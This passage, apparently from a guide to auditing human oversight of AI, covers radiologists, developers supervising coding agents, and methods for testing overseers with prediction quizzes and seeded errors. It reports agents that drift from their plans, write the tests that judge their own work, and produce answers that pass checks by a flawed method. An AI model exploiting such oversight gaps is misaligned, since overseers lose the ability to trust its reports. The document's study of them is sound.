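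The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how a radiologist updates her beliefs. In simplified notation, it is

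ln(her final odds) = b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(odds from her own reading)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what she has already seen. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

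Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds that the patient has a particular disease at 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags the disease. Its flags are four times as common among patients who have the disease as among those who don't. If she treats the flag as independent and gives it full weight, her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), they become 2 to 1, or 67%.

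| Why the AI flagged the disease | Correct answer | Treated as independent, full weight | Treated as independent, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow she saw | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Something equally informative that she missed | 80% | 80% | 67% |

Giving the AI less weight reduces the harm from double counting, but it also makes her underuse the flag when the AI has picked up something new. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would help with one row of the table and hurt with the other. She needs to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with her own.

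The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its output and checked their understanding with questions. The three pilots who remembered the autothrottles only when prompted had a similar problem. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which people can recite but don't apply when they need it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They inferred the two mistakes from the probabilities radiologists gave, and leave open whether radiologists misunderstood the AI or just combined the evidence badly. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and the specialists' combined opinion may sometimes be wrong.

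A doctor may also get worse at reading cases herself as she works with AI. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied cancer specialists who used AI at work for a year. Early improvements in their work hid a gradual dulling of expert judgement, which the researchers call "intuition rust" and which later developed into a loss of skill. A specialist could then understand the AI well and still miss its errors because her own judgement has worsened. A test of how well she caught errors in her first month would overstate how well she can catch them a year later.

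### Four assumptions that developers make about software agents

A software agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw such agents. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

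They did much of their oversight before the agent started work. Some listed things the agent must never delete. Many worked out a plan with it or split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards. The checking was hard because they had to understand a lot of code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed something, they had to check for new changes elsewhere. To cope, they relied on four assumptions.

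Suppose an online shop wants free delivery on orders of $50 or more before discounts, but the agent writes code that checks the price after discounts. A customer with a $60 order and a $15 voucher then pays for delivery when she shouldn't.

The first assumption is that the agent's plan shows what it did. One developer who looked only at the plan and the result said "I don't care what it does in between". This check works if the agent follows the plan and the plan is detailed enough to reveal a mistake. But other developers described agents that went off on tangents, or made a technical decision and then contradicted it hours later. In the shop example, the plan might just be "add free delivery for orders of $50 or more", which fits both the right and the wrong code.

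Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the expected one, so reading test results is much quicker than reading code. One developer thought nobody would need to look at the code if the specification fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted and the code passed every test. But he or she insisted that people must take full responsibility for the tests. Those conditions are hard to meet. If the agent wrote the tests for the shop, it might try orders of $40 and $60 without vouchers, and both would pass. Tests of what customers see may also not show whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

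A third assumption was that a quick look would reveal any problems. Developers skimmed the names and inputs of functions, read the agent's summary of its changes, or asked it to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. They could spot a missing file or an unnecessary function this way, but probably not a discount subtracted one line too early. One developer checked whether the agent's work matched its stated reasons, and took a match as a sign that the work was right. But if the agent has misread the request, its reasons and its work may match and both be wrong.

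Finally, developers thought it reasonable to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this assumption. One developer usually trusted the agent about code libraries they had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Such trust is reasonable for a demonstration, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. It is risky in important software, because developers are least able to recognise mistakes in areas they don't know.

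One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks and both right on 81%, so at most about 1.2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. But if they make the same mistake on 8% of tasks, and each is wrong alone on another 2%, they will agree on 96% of tasks and 8.3% of those answers will be wrong, which is hardly better than the 10% error rate of a single agent.

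A single misunderstanding can make all four checks fail. The shop's developer could approve the plan, see the tests pass, skim the code and get the same answer from a second agent that misread the request in the same way, and feel that she had checked the work four times.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these assumptions "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". Two of the researchers disagreed about whether the assumptions were risky shortcuts or ways of coping until they went back to the interviews to examine the developers' reasons. Agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to check everything, so people settle for checks that seem good enough. The developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One read every line of code for serious projects, another sometimes checked an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's, and a third let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

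This is a fair defence of the developers, but it doesn't show that their checks work. The study didn't count the errors they missed. A developer with little time may have good reasons to rely on passing tests, but her employer can't assume that she catches the errors the tests miss. Her job may also be harder now. The developers in the study gave their agents small tasks, which made review easier, and agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

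### Right answers from the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh give real examples of errors that such checks can miss. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the laboratory's limits and passed. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the answer.

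Suppose that five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 6, which is also the third fly's figure. If the third fly speeds up by only 1 next time and the others do the same as before, the average is 5, but an agent that uses only the third fly's figure will report 1.

In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward in each frame of a video. The project's lead researcher checked the work quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This worked much better than skimming code, because he knew what a walking fly should look like.

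But he also described an error that his plot might not show. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, even though the code still runs and the plot looks right.

Reading everything the agent did isn't a practical alternative. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that had to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words.

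Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know an agent's capabilities, observe its work, control it, and intervene in time. The builders of the agents they studied had mostly concentrated on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, and neglected the knowledge and observation that overseers need to tell when to intervene.

Their evidence comes from a few episodes, so it can't show how common such errors are. Samir Passi also co-wrote the studies of developers and cancer specialists, so the three studies are not fully independent. The laboratory's staff were better placed than most overseers because they had chosen the tasks and already knew the correct answers.

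### Shared and distinctive errors

In three of the four settings, people risked counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists risked this with the X-ray, the intelligence officers with the quiet week, and the developer with two agents may have too. An auditor can check for this by asking whether the overseer's judgement and the system's output depend on the same image, record or prompt. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

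Pilots and developers filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions that usually hold. Pulling the throttles back normally reduces power, and good code normally passes its tests. The intelligence officers also had to fill gaps, but they had little way to check whether their explanations were right, even in ordinary cases.

Other problems were more specific to one setting. A pilot's false belief about the throttles can become true within seconds, when the aircraft passes 64 knots, so she has to know the rules and which one applies now. Only the police staff replaced the system's output with their own advice while their managers kept crediting the system. The radiologists were the only group shown to give a system too little weight.

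Unlike the other systems, a software agent can produce much of the evidence that developers use to check it. It can write the plan, the code, the tests and the summary, whereas the radiologists' AI couldn't change the X-ray. A developer who wants an independent check has to supply some of the evidence herself, for instance by working out, before she looks at anything the agent has written, what a customer with a $60 order and a $15 voucher should pay.

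## Finding out what overseers believe

Asking overseers whether they understand a system gives an auditor only weak evidence, because people often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Allegheny's screeners, for instance, said they were prepared to use the tool, but that didn't show what they thought went into the score. A better method is to write down what overseers believe, turn those beliefs into predictions and compare the predictions with what the system does.

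### Why people overrate their understanding

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and then rated themselves again. People rated themselves lower after explaining than before, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies (effect size 0.49). They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

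Expertise may not protect overseers from overestimating their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones. It is less clear whether people claim more understanding when they feel they ought to have it. Gaviria and Corredor found this effect in earlier experiments, but not in their 2024 experiment with 255 students.

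Some of the illusion of understanding may come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I operate it?" or "What happens inside it?" So an overseer who says she understands the system may mean, correctly, that she knows how to operate it. Better wording might help, but even an accurate self-rating wouldn't tell an auditor which of her beliefs are wrong.

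Technical staff can also misread tools designed to explain a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted incomes and one of two tools for charting how each input affected its predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions spiked at that age. Only four participants noticed anything odd. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

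Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about charts that each had an axis showing a score, such as how much an input had contributed to a prediction. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% on each of the other two types. About half didn't understand it at all, and often thought it was the model's prediction. The researchers showed 97 of the respondents charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs looked like the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the other respondents, but they weren't significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it unready for use.

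Still, people who were more confident that they understood the charts did better on four factual questions about them (a correlation of 0.49), as did people with more machine learning experience. An auditor could use confidence to decide whom to interview first, but not to exempt anyone from the test.

### Step 1: describe what the system does

The auditor first needs an accurate description of the system to compare overseers' beliefs with. The description should cover the system's inputs, how the system combines them, and what happens to the result before it reaches the overseer's screen. The auditor should check any vendor documentation against some real outputs, because it may describe an old version.

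If the vendor won't disclose how the system works, the auditor can build a description by testing it. She copies a real file, changes one input, reruns the system and records the result. She needs to repeat this on varied files, because one input's effect may depend on another. Suppose a loan system deducts points for a missing payslip only if the applicant is self-employed. An auditor who tests only employees' files will conclude that a missing payslip has no effect. With 12 inputs and 30 files, changing each input once takes 360 reruns. Changing every pair of inputs would take another 1,980, so she might test only the pairs that overseers mention.

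The auditor can check an overseer's belief about an input by changing only that input in a test copy of the system and seeing whether the output changes. Without a test copy, she can search the logs for past cases that differ in only one recorded input, though they may also differ in ways nobody recorded. If neither method gives a clear answer, she should mark the effect as unknown instead of counting the overseer's belief about it as wrong.

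If the system is a language model, asking it how it behaves is no substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that these models' descriptions of themselves are generic. One of the paper's methods is closer to what an auditor needs. It involves writing concrete scenarios, running the model through them and recording whether it takes the action in question.

Such systems may also give different outputs for the same file. If they do, the auditor should run each case perhaps 20 times. If the system approves a claim in 14 of those runs, it approves that claim about 70% of the time, and nobody could reliably predict a single run. For the test, she can choose cases that come out the same way in at least 19 runs, or ask overseers how many runs out of ten would end in approval. She should also ask whether they expect the same file to get the same output tomorrow, because some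 may not know that the output can vary.

Random variation also makes a system harder to learn. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged about 80% or more when the algorithm ranked posts by likes, but just over 60% when the researchers added noise to the counts. Some of that drop was unavoidable because participants could not predict the noise.

### Steps 2 and 3: watch overseers work, then ask what would change the output

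The auditor next goes through about ten real files with each overseer. The files should include ordinary and odd cases, and both outputs she approved and outputs she overrode. With the whole file in front of her, the overseer thinks aloud, saying what she is looking at and what she expects the system to do before she sees its output. The auditor should record what the overseer does as well as what she says, since she may not notice that a score has changed her mind.

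After each file, the auditor asks the overseer what would have to be different for the system to give another answer, and what could change without affecting it. These questions are harder to answer vaguely than "How does it work?" The answers also reveal beliefs that the overseer might not think of as a theory.

The auditor should wait until then to show her a list of possible inputs, because asking "Does it use the postcode?" too early may suggest that it does. The list should include some plausible inputs that the system doesn't use. In Popowski and colleagues' study, when the algorithm ignored likes, views and other measures of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used them.

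Overseers should do this separately, because in a meeting the others may agree with whoever speaks first. But if the team usually discusses puzzling outputs, as Allegheny's screeners did, the auditor should hold a group session afterwards. She can then compare the group's conclusions with the individual ones to find out whether discussion corrects mistakes or spreads them.

### Steps 4 and 5: write the theories as predictions and choose cases

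People often state a theory too vaguely for anything to disprove it. One participant in Popowski and colleagues' study thought the ranking "had something to do with" views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden. More than 50 participants described adding features after a practice question contradicted a simpler theory. They seldom said how the features combined, so almost any result could fit their theories.

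The auditor has to ask the overseer what happens when one feature should raise the score and another should lower it. She then writes the overseer's theory as a prediction, such as "if the number of children rises and nothing else changes, the score rises", and asks the overseer to correct it before either of them sees any results. If the overseer can only say that the system "looks at the whole family", the auditor should record that she has no prediction to test.

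The system in the household example doubles the number of adults and subtracts the number of children, but the worker thought a score equals 0.4 + 0.6 × children. The auditor could ask her which of two households will score higher.

| Household A | Household B | Higher by her theory | Higher in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adult, 1 child | 4 adults, 5 children | B (1.0 against 3.4) | B (1 against 3) |
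| 2 adults, 1 child | 2 adults, 4 children | B (1.0 against 2.8) | A (3 against 0) |
| 1 adult, 5 children | 3 adults, 1 child | A (3.4 against 1.0) | B (−3 against 5) |
| 2 adults, 2 children | 4 adults, 2 children | Neither (1.6 each) | B (2 against 6) |

The first pair is ordinary, since she will get it right despite being wrong about the system. The second and third are diagnostic. Only the number of adults differs in the last pair, so if she confidently chooses B, she probably has a belief about adults that she didn't mention in the interview.

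An auditor who has no accurate description of the system can still use overseers' disagreements. If one overseer thinks that children raise the score and another thinks that adults do, the auditor can find past cases where their theories predict different outputs, so at least one must be wrong, and look up what the system did.

The instructions for the test also matter. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers useful wording. It tells participants to guess what the "robot" (a language model) will answer, even if they think the robot is wrong, and asks for their confidence and a short reason. An overseer who thinks an exam answer deserves eight marks but expects the model to give it six should write six.

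A prediction test can't replace the interviews, because the auditor can test only theories she knows about, and the test may pass someone who has found a lucky correlation, like the participant who always chose the shorter post. But the interviews don't show how often a theory fails. An auditor who has time for only one method should interview if she has a handful of overseers and a new system. If she has hundreds of overseers and a list of theories from an earlier audit, she would learn more from a test.

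### Step 6: score ordinary and diagnostic cases separately

Suppose a worker predicts whether a system will flag each of 60 cases.

| Cases | Correct predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Diagnostic | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| All | 41 of 60 | 68% |

The worker predicts ordinary cases very well but is usually wrong when her theory and the system disagree. Someone who saw only her total score might conclude that her understanding is fair but patchy. The total also depends on how many cases of each kind the auditor chose. With 50 ordinary and 10 diagnostic cases, she would score about 79%.

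If diagnostic cases make up 5% of her daily work, she is right about 87% of the time:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 25% = 86.75%

This gives her little reason to doubt her theory. In a month with 200 cases, she would be wrong about 19 of the 190 ordinary cases and seven or eight of the 10 diagnostic ones. So most of her surprises would come from cases where the theory usually works, and she could easily blame bad luck for the rest too.

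Five out of 20 is also too low for guessing, since someone who tossed a coin for each case would do this badly only about 2% of the time. By definition, a worker who followed her stated theory exactly would get every diagnostic case wrong, so this worker followed it on 15 of the 20. If she had got 18 right, the auditor should suspect that the written record of her theory is wrong, or that she doesn't act on the theory she states.

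Twenty cases are enough to show a large gap but not to measure it precisely. With this result, the worker's true success rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47% on diagnostic cases, compared with 77% to 96% on ordinary cases. The auditor should also score each belief separately, because if the 20 cases test four beliefs with five cases each, the worker may be entirely right about one and entirely wrong about the other three.

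The auditor can also compare workers case by case. If two workers get the same five diagnostic cases right, asking each other would rarely help. If each gets a different five right, they know different things about the system and could learn from each other.

When workers predict a number, the auditor should check whether their predictions are consistently too high or too low. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show various traits. Their predictions correlated with the measured strength of all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but people overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones. The overestimates were large, with effect sizes from 0.74 to 1.19. Correlation alone can't reveal this bias, because someone who predicts 8, 7 and 6 when the true values are 5, 4 and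 3 has a perfect correlation despite being three points too high every time.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a worker can recognise a wrong output, which takes a separate test with seeded errors.

### Step 7: repeat the test after updates

After an update, the auditor should run the old test cases through the new version before she tests anyone. Suppose the vendor of the household system reduces the weight on adults from 2 to 1. In the first pair in the household table, household A now scores higher than household B (0 against −1). The worker's theory still favours B, so an ordinary case has become a diagnostic one. If the auditor used the old answers, she would mark the worker's wrong answer as right.

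Running a fixed set of cases every week can also reveal changes the vendor didn't announce. If the system's outputs vary between runs, the auditor should compare how often each output occurs, or she will mistake normal variation for an update. If the system adapts to each user, she should run the cases from the overseer's own account.

Overseers need new cases each time an auditor questions them, since they may remember the old answers, but the type of question should stay the same. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, notes that methods of studying mental models rest on different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. An auditor who interviews overseers one year and quizzes them the next will have the same difficulty.

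A quiz can also measure smaller changes in belief if it asks how confident people are. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices who used a chatbot to fix problems in machine-learning models. Before and after the task, participants rated their confidence in statements about which errors and solutions were relevant. The statements were about the task rather than the chatbot, but an auditor could use the same format to measure workers' beliefs about a system. If a worker's confidence in the false belief that children raise the score falls from 90% to 60%, she has started to doubt it, but a true-or-false question would not detect the change.

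### Keeping the exercise separate from appraisal

Overseers who think the auditor is grading them may hide their doubts, repeat the training manual or ask colleagues for the answers. The auditor would then learn what they think management wants to hear. To avoid this, she needs to settle several things before the first interview:

- **Who runs it:** someone who has no say over the overseers' pay, shifts or promotion.
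- **What managers see:** results for each belief, such as "seven of nine overseers think children raise the score", without names. In a team of three even this could identify people, so she should combine small teams.
- **What she can't keep confidential:** if she may have to report a fault that is harming people, she should say so at the start.
- **Whose time it takes:** the employer should reduce caseload targets for the day, or taking part will lower the overseers' own scores.
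- **What overseers get back:** the correct answers and the reasons for them, as far as the vendor and employer allow. This should be easy to offer, since staff such as Allegheny's wanted to know more about their tool.

The auditor should also explain that she chose the cases because the worker's theory would fail on them. If the worker hears only that she got 25%, she will reasonably take the score as a judgment of her work.

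Some employers need to know whether a particular person is fit to oversee a system, as an airline does with its pilots. The employer should call this an appraisal and run it separately, with different cases and published criteria. If managers use the confidential results to appraise people instead, overseers will be more guarded the next time an auditor asks what they believe.

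## Testing whether overseers catch errors

An overseer can predict a system's outputs well and still approve its mistakes. An auditor can find out how many she approves by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among normal outputs and counting how many she notices.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs. Fifty are seeded errors, and the auditor has checked that the other 950 are correct. The overseers flag 15 of the errors and 38 of the correct outputs. Their managers see 53 overrides, a rate of 5.3%, which looks healthy for a system that is wrong about 5% of the time. The auditor can work out two more useful figures:

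catch rate = errors flagged / all errors = 15 / 50 = 30%

false alarm rate = correct outputs flagged / all correct outputs = 38 / 950 = 4%

Very different teams can have the same override rate.

| Team | Errors flagged (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 3 | 5.3% | 100% |
| The team in the example | 15 | 38 | 5.3% | 30% |
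| Flags outputs at random | 3 | 50 | 5.3% | 6% |

Like the exam tutor, the team in the example makes things worse if it changes every output it flags, because the number of wrong outputs rises from 50 to at least 73.

Fifty errors give only a rough estimate of the team's catch rate, which could plausibly be from 19% to 44% (a 95% interval). The false alarm rate is more certain, at 3% to 5%, because the team had 950 chances to raise a false alarm.

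### Ability to spot errors and readiness to flag them

A team can catch a larger share of errors just by flagging more cases. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore propose using signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well people can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error, given the evidence they have noticed).

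The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the team in the example, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(4%) is −1.75, so d′ is about 1.23. A team that can't tell errors from correct outputs has a d′ of zero. With a d′ of 1.23, an overseer who saw one wrong and one correct output side by side would identify the wrong one about 81% of the time.

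Now suppose a manager tells the team to flag anything doubtful. If the team's sensitivity stays the same and its false alarm rate rises to 20%, its catch rate rises to about 65%. It catches more than twice as many errors, but it also flags 190 correct outputs instead of 38. The higher catch rate doesn't mean that the overseers have become better at recognising errors, but it may be worth the extra false alarms when a missed error could kill someone and a second look takes a few minutes.

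The auditor also has to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that before auditors can test whether overseers notice unfair outputs, they need a standard of fairness, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

A test can easily measure how well overseers do the task instead of how well they catch the system's errors. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, used d′ to measure how well students found weapons and other forbidden items in baggage with an automated aid. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its d′ was 1.68. A student who copied all its answers would also score 1.68 but would catch none of its mistakes. With one type of alarm, the students did worse than the aid alone when it was 90% reliable, though there were only six students at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less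 accurate than the aid. An auditor shouldn't do that, since such a person may be the overseer on duty.

### Long reviews that add little

Review time is no better than the override rate as a measure of error-catching. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so each had a right answer. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AIs, and the instructions stated roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main results come from the other 32.

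| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent over 50% longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI. They were right only one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their lead was larger on a second measure that also counted their confidence in each decision, but it was still borderline (p of 0.05 to 0.06). Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can make people less careful and lead to worse decisions. The evidence that the better AI made recruiters faster is much stronger than the evidence that it made their decisions worse.

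Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. They rejected about 26 of every 100 when only about 15 were wrong, so at least 11 rejections were mistakes. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other "well". The recruiters may have been responding to these descriptions rather than to the AIs' accuracy.

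Dell’Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. A recruiter can always find the right answer by checking, but checking takes effort, so she does it only when the AI leaves her unsure. Suppose she checks whenever she is less than 90% sure. A weak AI leaves her 80% sure about each of 100 candidates, so she checks them all and makes no mistakes. A better AI leaves her 95% sure about 80 of them. She accepts those without checking, and about four are wrong. A perfect AI would bring the mistakes back to zero.

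This recruiter knows exactly how reliable the AI is and decides that checking isn't worth the trouble, so a wrong theory isn't why she skips it. The model overstates how well checking works, though, since the real recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time without AI.

### Errors that the theory rules out

The overall catch rate doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are decisions on insurance claims, and the interviews have shown that the overseers think the system makes mistakes on large claims but is reliable on small ones. The auditor can split the 50 seeded errors between large and small claims.

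| Seeded errors | Number | Caught | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In large claims, where the theory expects errors | 20 | 13 | 65% | 2.14 |
| In small claims, where it rules them out | 30 | 2 | 7% | 0.25 |
| All | 50 | 15 | 30% | 1.23 |

The overseers catch many of the errors in large claims but miss most of those in small ones. The plausible range for the share caught is 43% to 82% for large claims and 2% to 21% for small ones. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

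The d′ figures in the table use the same 4% false alarm rate for both kinds of claim, which may be misleading. Suppose 300 of the 950 correct outputs concern large claims, and 36 of the 38 false alarms were among them. The false alarm rate is then 12% for large claims and only 0.3% for small ones, and d′ becomes 1.56 for large claims and 1.24 for small ones. On these figures, the overseers can partly distinguish right from wrong decisions on small claims, but they demand far more evidence before flagging an error because they believe such errors hardly ever happen. The company has the same problem either way, but an auditor needs separate false alarm rates to learn how this belief affects the overseers' decisions.

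### Choosing realistic errors

The overall figure of 30% depends on the auditor's choice of 20 large claims and 30 small ones. The team catches about 59% of the system's real errors if 90% of those errors are in large claims, but about 12% if only 10% are.

Test examples drawn from the log of errors that overseers have caught will overstate the catch rate, because the log contains mostly the kinds of errors they are good at catching. Suppose the system makes 40 errors in large claims and 60 in small ones. At the catch rates above, the log will hold 26 errors in large claims and four in small ones. An auditor who tests overseers with that mix will report a catch rate of 57%, nearly double the true 30%.

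The auditor can better learn the real mix of errors by picking past outputs at random and having experts check them thoroughly, whether or not anyone had flagged them. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the experts must check about 5,000 to find 50 errors, but even a dozen errors may reveal a kind that nobody had thought to seed. The auditor can then use seeded errors to estimate the catch rate for each kind and weight those rates by how common each kind is.

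The test errors should also be as subtle as real ones and, as far as the auditor's resources allow, about as rare. Catching a claim for −$400 shows only that someone is paying minimal attention. Zhou lists the rarity of forbidden items as one of the main difficulties of baggage screening, so a team that sees one error in every 20 outputs during a test may do worse when real errors appear once in 500.

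A test for people who oversee software agents should include some errors in the agent's steps rather than its final output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group gave an acceptable answer, so a test with only wrong answers would not cover that kind of mistake.

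### Why an overseer missed an error

An overseer who approves a wrong output may have a wrong theory of how the system works, but she may also be tired, rushed, powerless or afraid to disagree. Gaube and colleagues break the job into stages that help separate these causes. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able and willing to act, and a suitable action must be available. A wrong theory can affect what she notices and how she interprets it.

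The auditor can change one thing at a time and see whether the catch rate improves. She needs new errors of the same kinds each time, and ideally enough overseers to divide at random between the conditions. Suppose she gets these results:

| What the auditor changes | Catch rate, large claims | Catch rate, small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 7% |
| Gives overseers twice as long | 72% | 8% |
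| Warns them that the batch contains errors | 75% | 10% |
| Asks in confidence which outputs look wrong | 68% | 7% |
| Explains how the system really handles claims | 66% | 50% |

More time and a warning both help a little with large claims, so haste and inattention explain some of those misses. For small claims, only the explanation makes much difference, which suggests that the workers had a wrong theory of the system. But the explanation may have worked just by drawing attention to small claims. To test this, the auditor could tell another group to check small claims carefully without saying why.

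Other causes would produce different results. If overseers were too rushed, extra time should help them catch more errors in both kinds of claim. If they were inattentive, the warning should help with both, and the catch rate would probably fall during a shift. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people whose software agents keep asking for permission stop looking closely at what they approve.

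Overseers who were afraid to disagree with the system, or unable to, would identify many more errors when asked confidentially than they override at work. To tell whether the cause is fear or lack of power, the auditor can check whether the software lets overseers change the output, and what happened the last few times someone did. If nothing in the table helps, she should give the same files and screen to an expert who knows how the system works. If the expert misses the errors too, the screen probably lacks the information needed to catch them.

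Overseers can also miss errors that they could catch without any theory of how the system works. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were right, so they could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

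When the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was 5, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no clear difference. Teachers therefore deferred to the AI slightly more than to a colleague, but only when the suggested mark was too harsh, and most of the gap was present with either label.

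The researchers suggest that teachers left the AI's harsh marks unchanged because they thought it was competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had marked the exercise, so they call this evidence suggestive. An auditor can still use the basic design. Overseers who leave an error uncorrected when the correct answer is in front of them need something other than training in how the system works.

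### Whether wrong theories cause missed errors

The invented results above would be good evidence that a wrong theory causes overseers to miss errors, because the auditor changed the theory and the catch rate rose. Published experiments have come close to this design but have not quite matched it.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied an AI's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their experiments, both what people believed about the AI's abilities and how well they and the AI performed together depended on how simple the boundary was to describe, how consistently the AI failed on the wrong side of it, and how many features described each case.

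Suppose three systems each get 20 of 100 claims wrong. The first fails on all 20 claims from abroad, so an overseer who knows this can catch every error by checking just those 20. The second fails on half of 40 foreign claims, so she has to check all 40. The third fails at random, so she has to check all 100. The systems are equally accurate, but the first is far easier to oversee if she knows where it fails. If she wrongly believes that it fails on large claims, she may check 20 large claims and find only the few errors among those that are also foreign.

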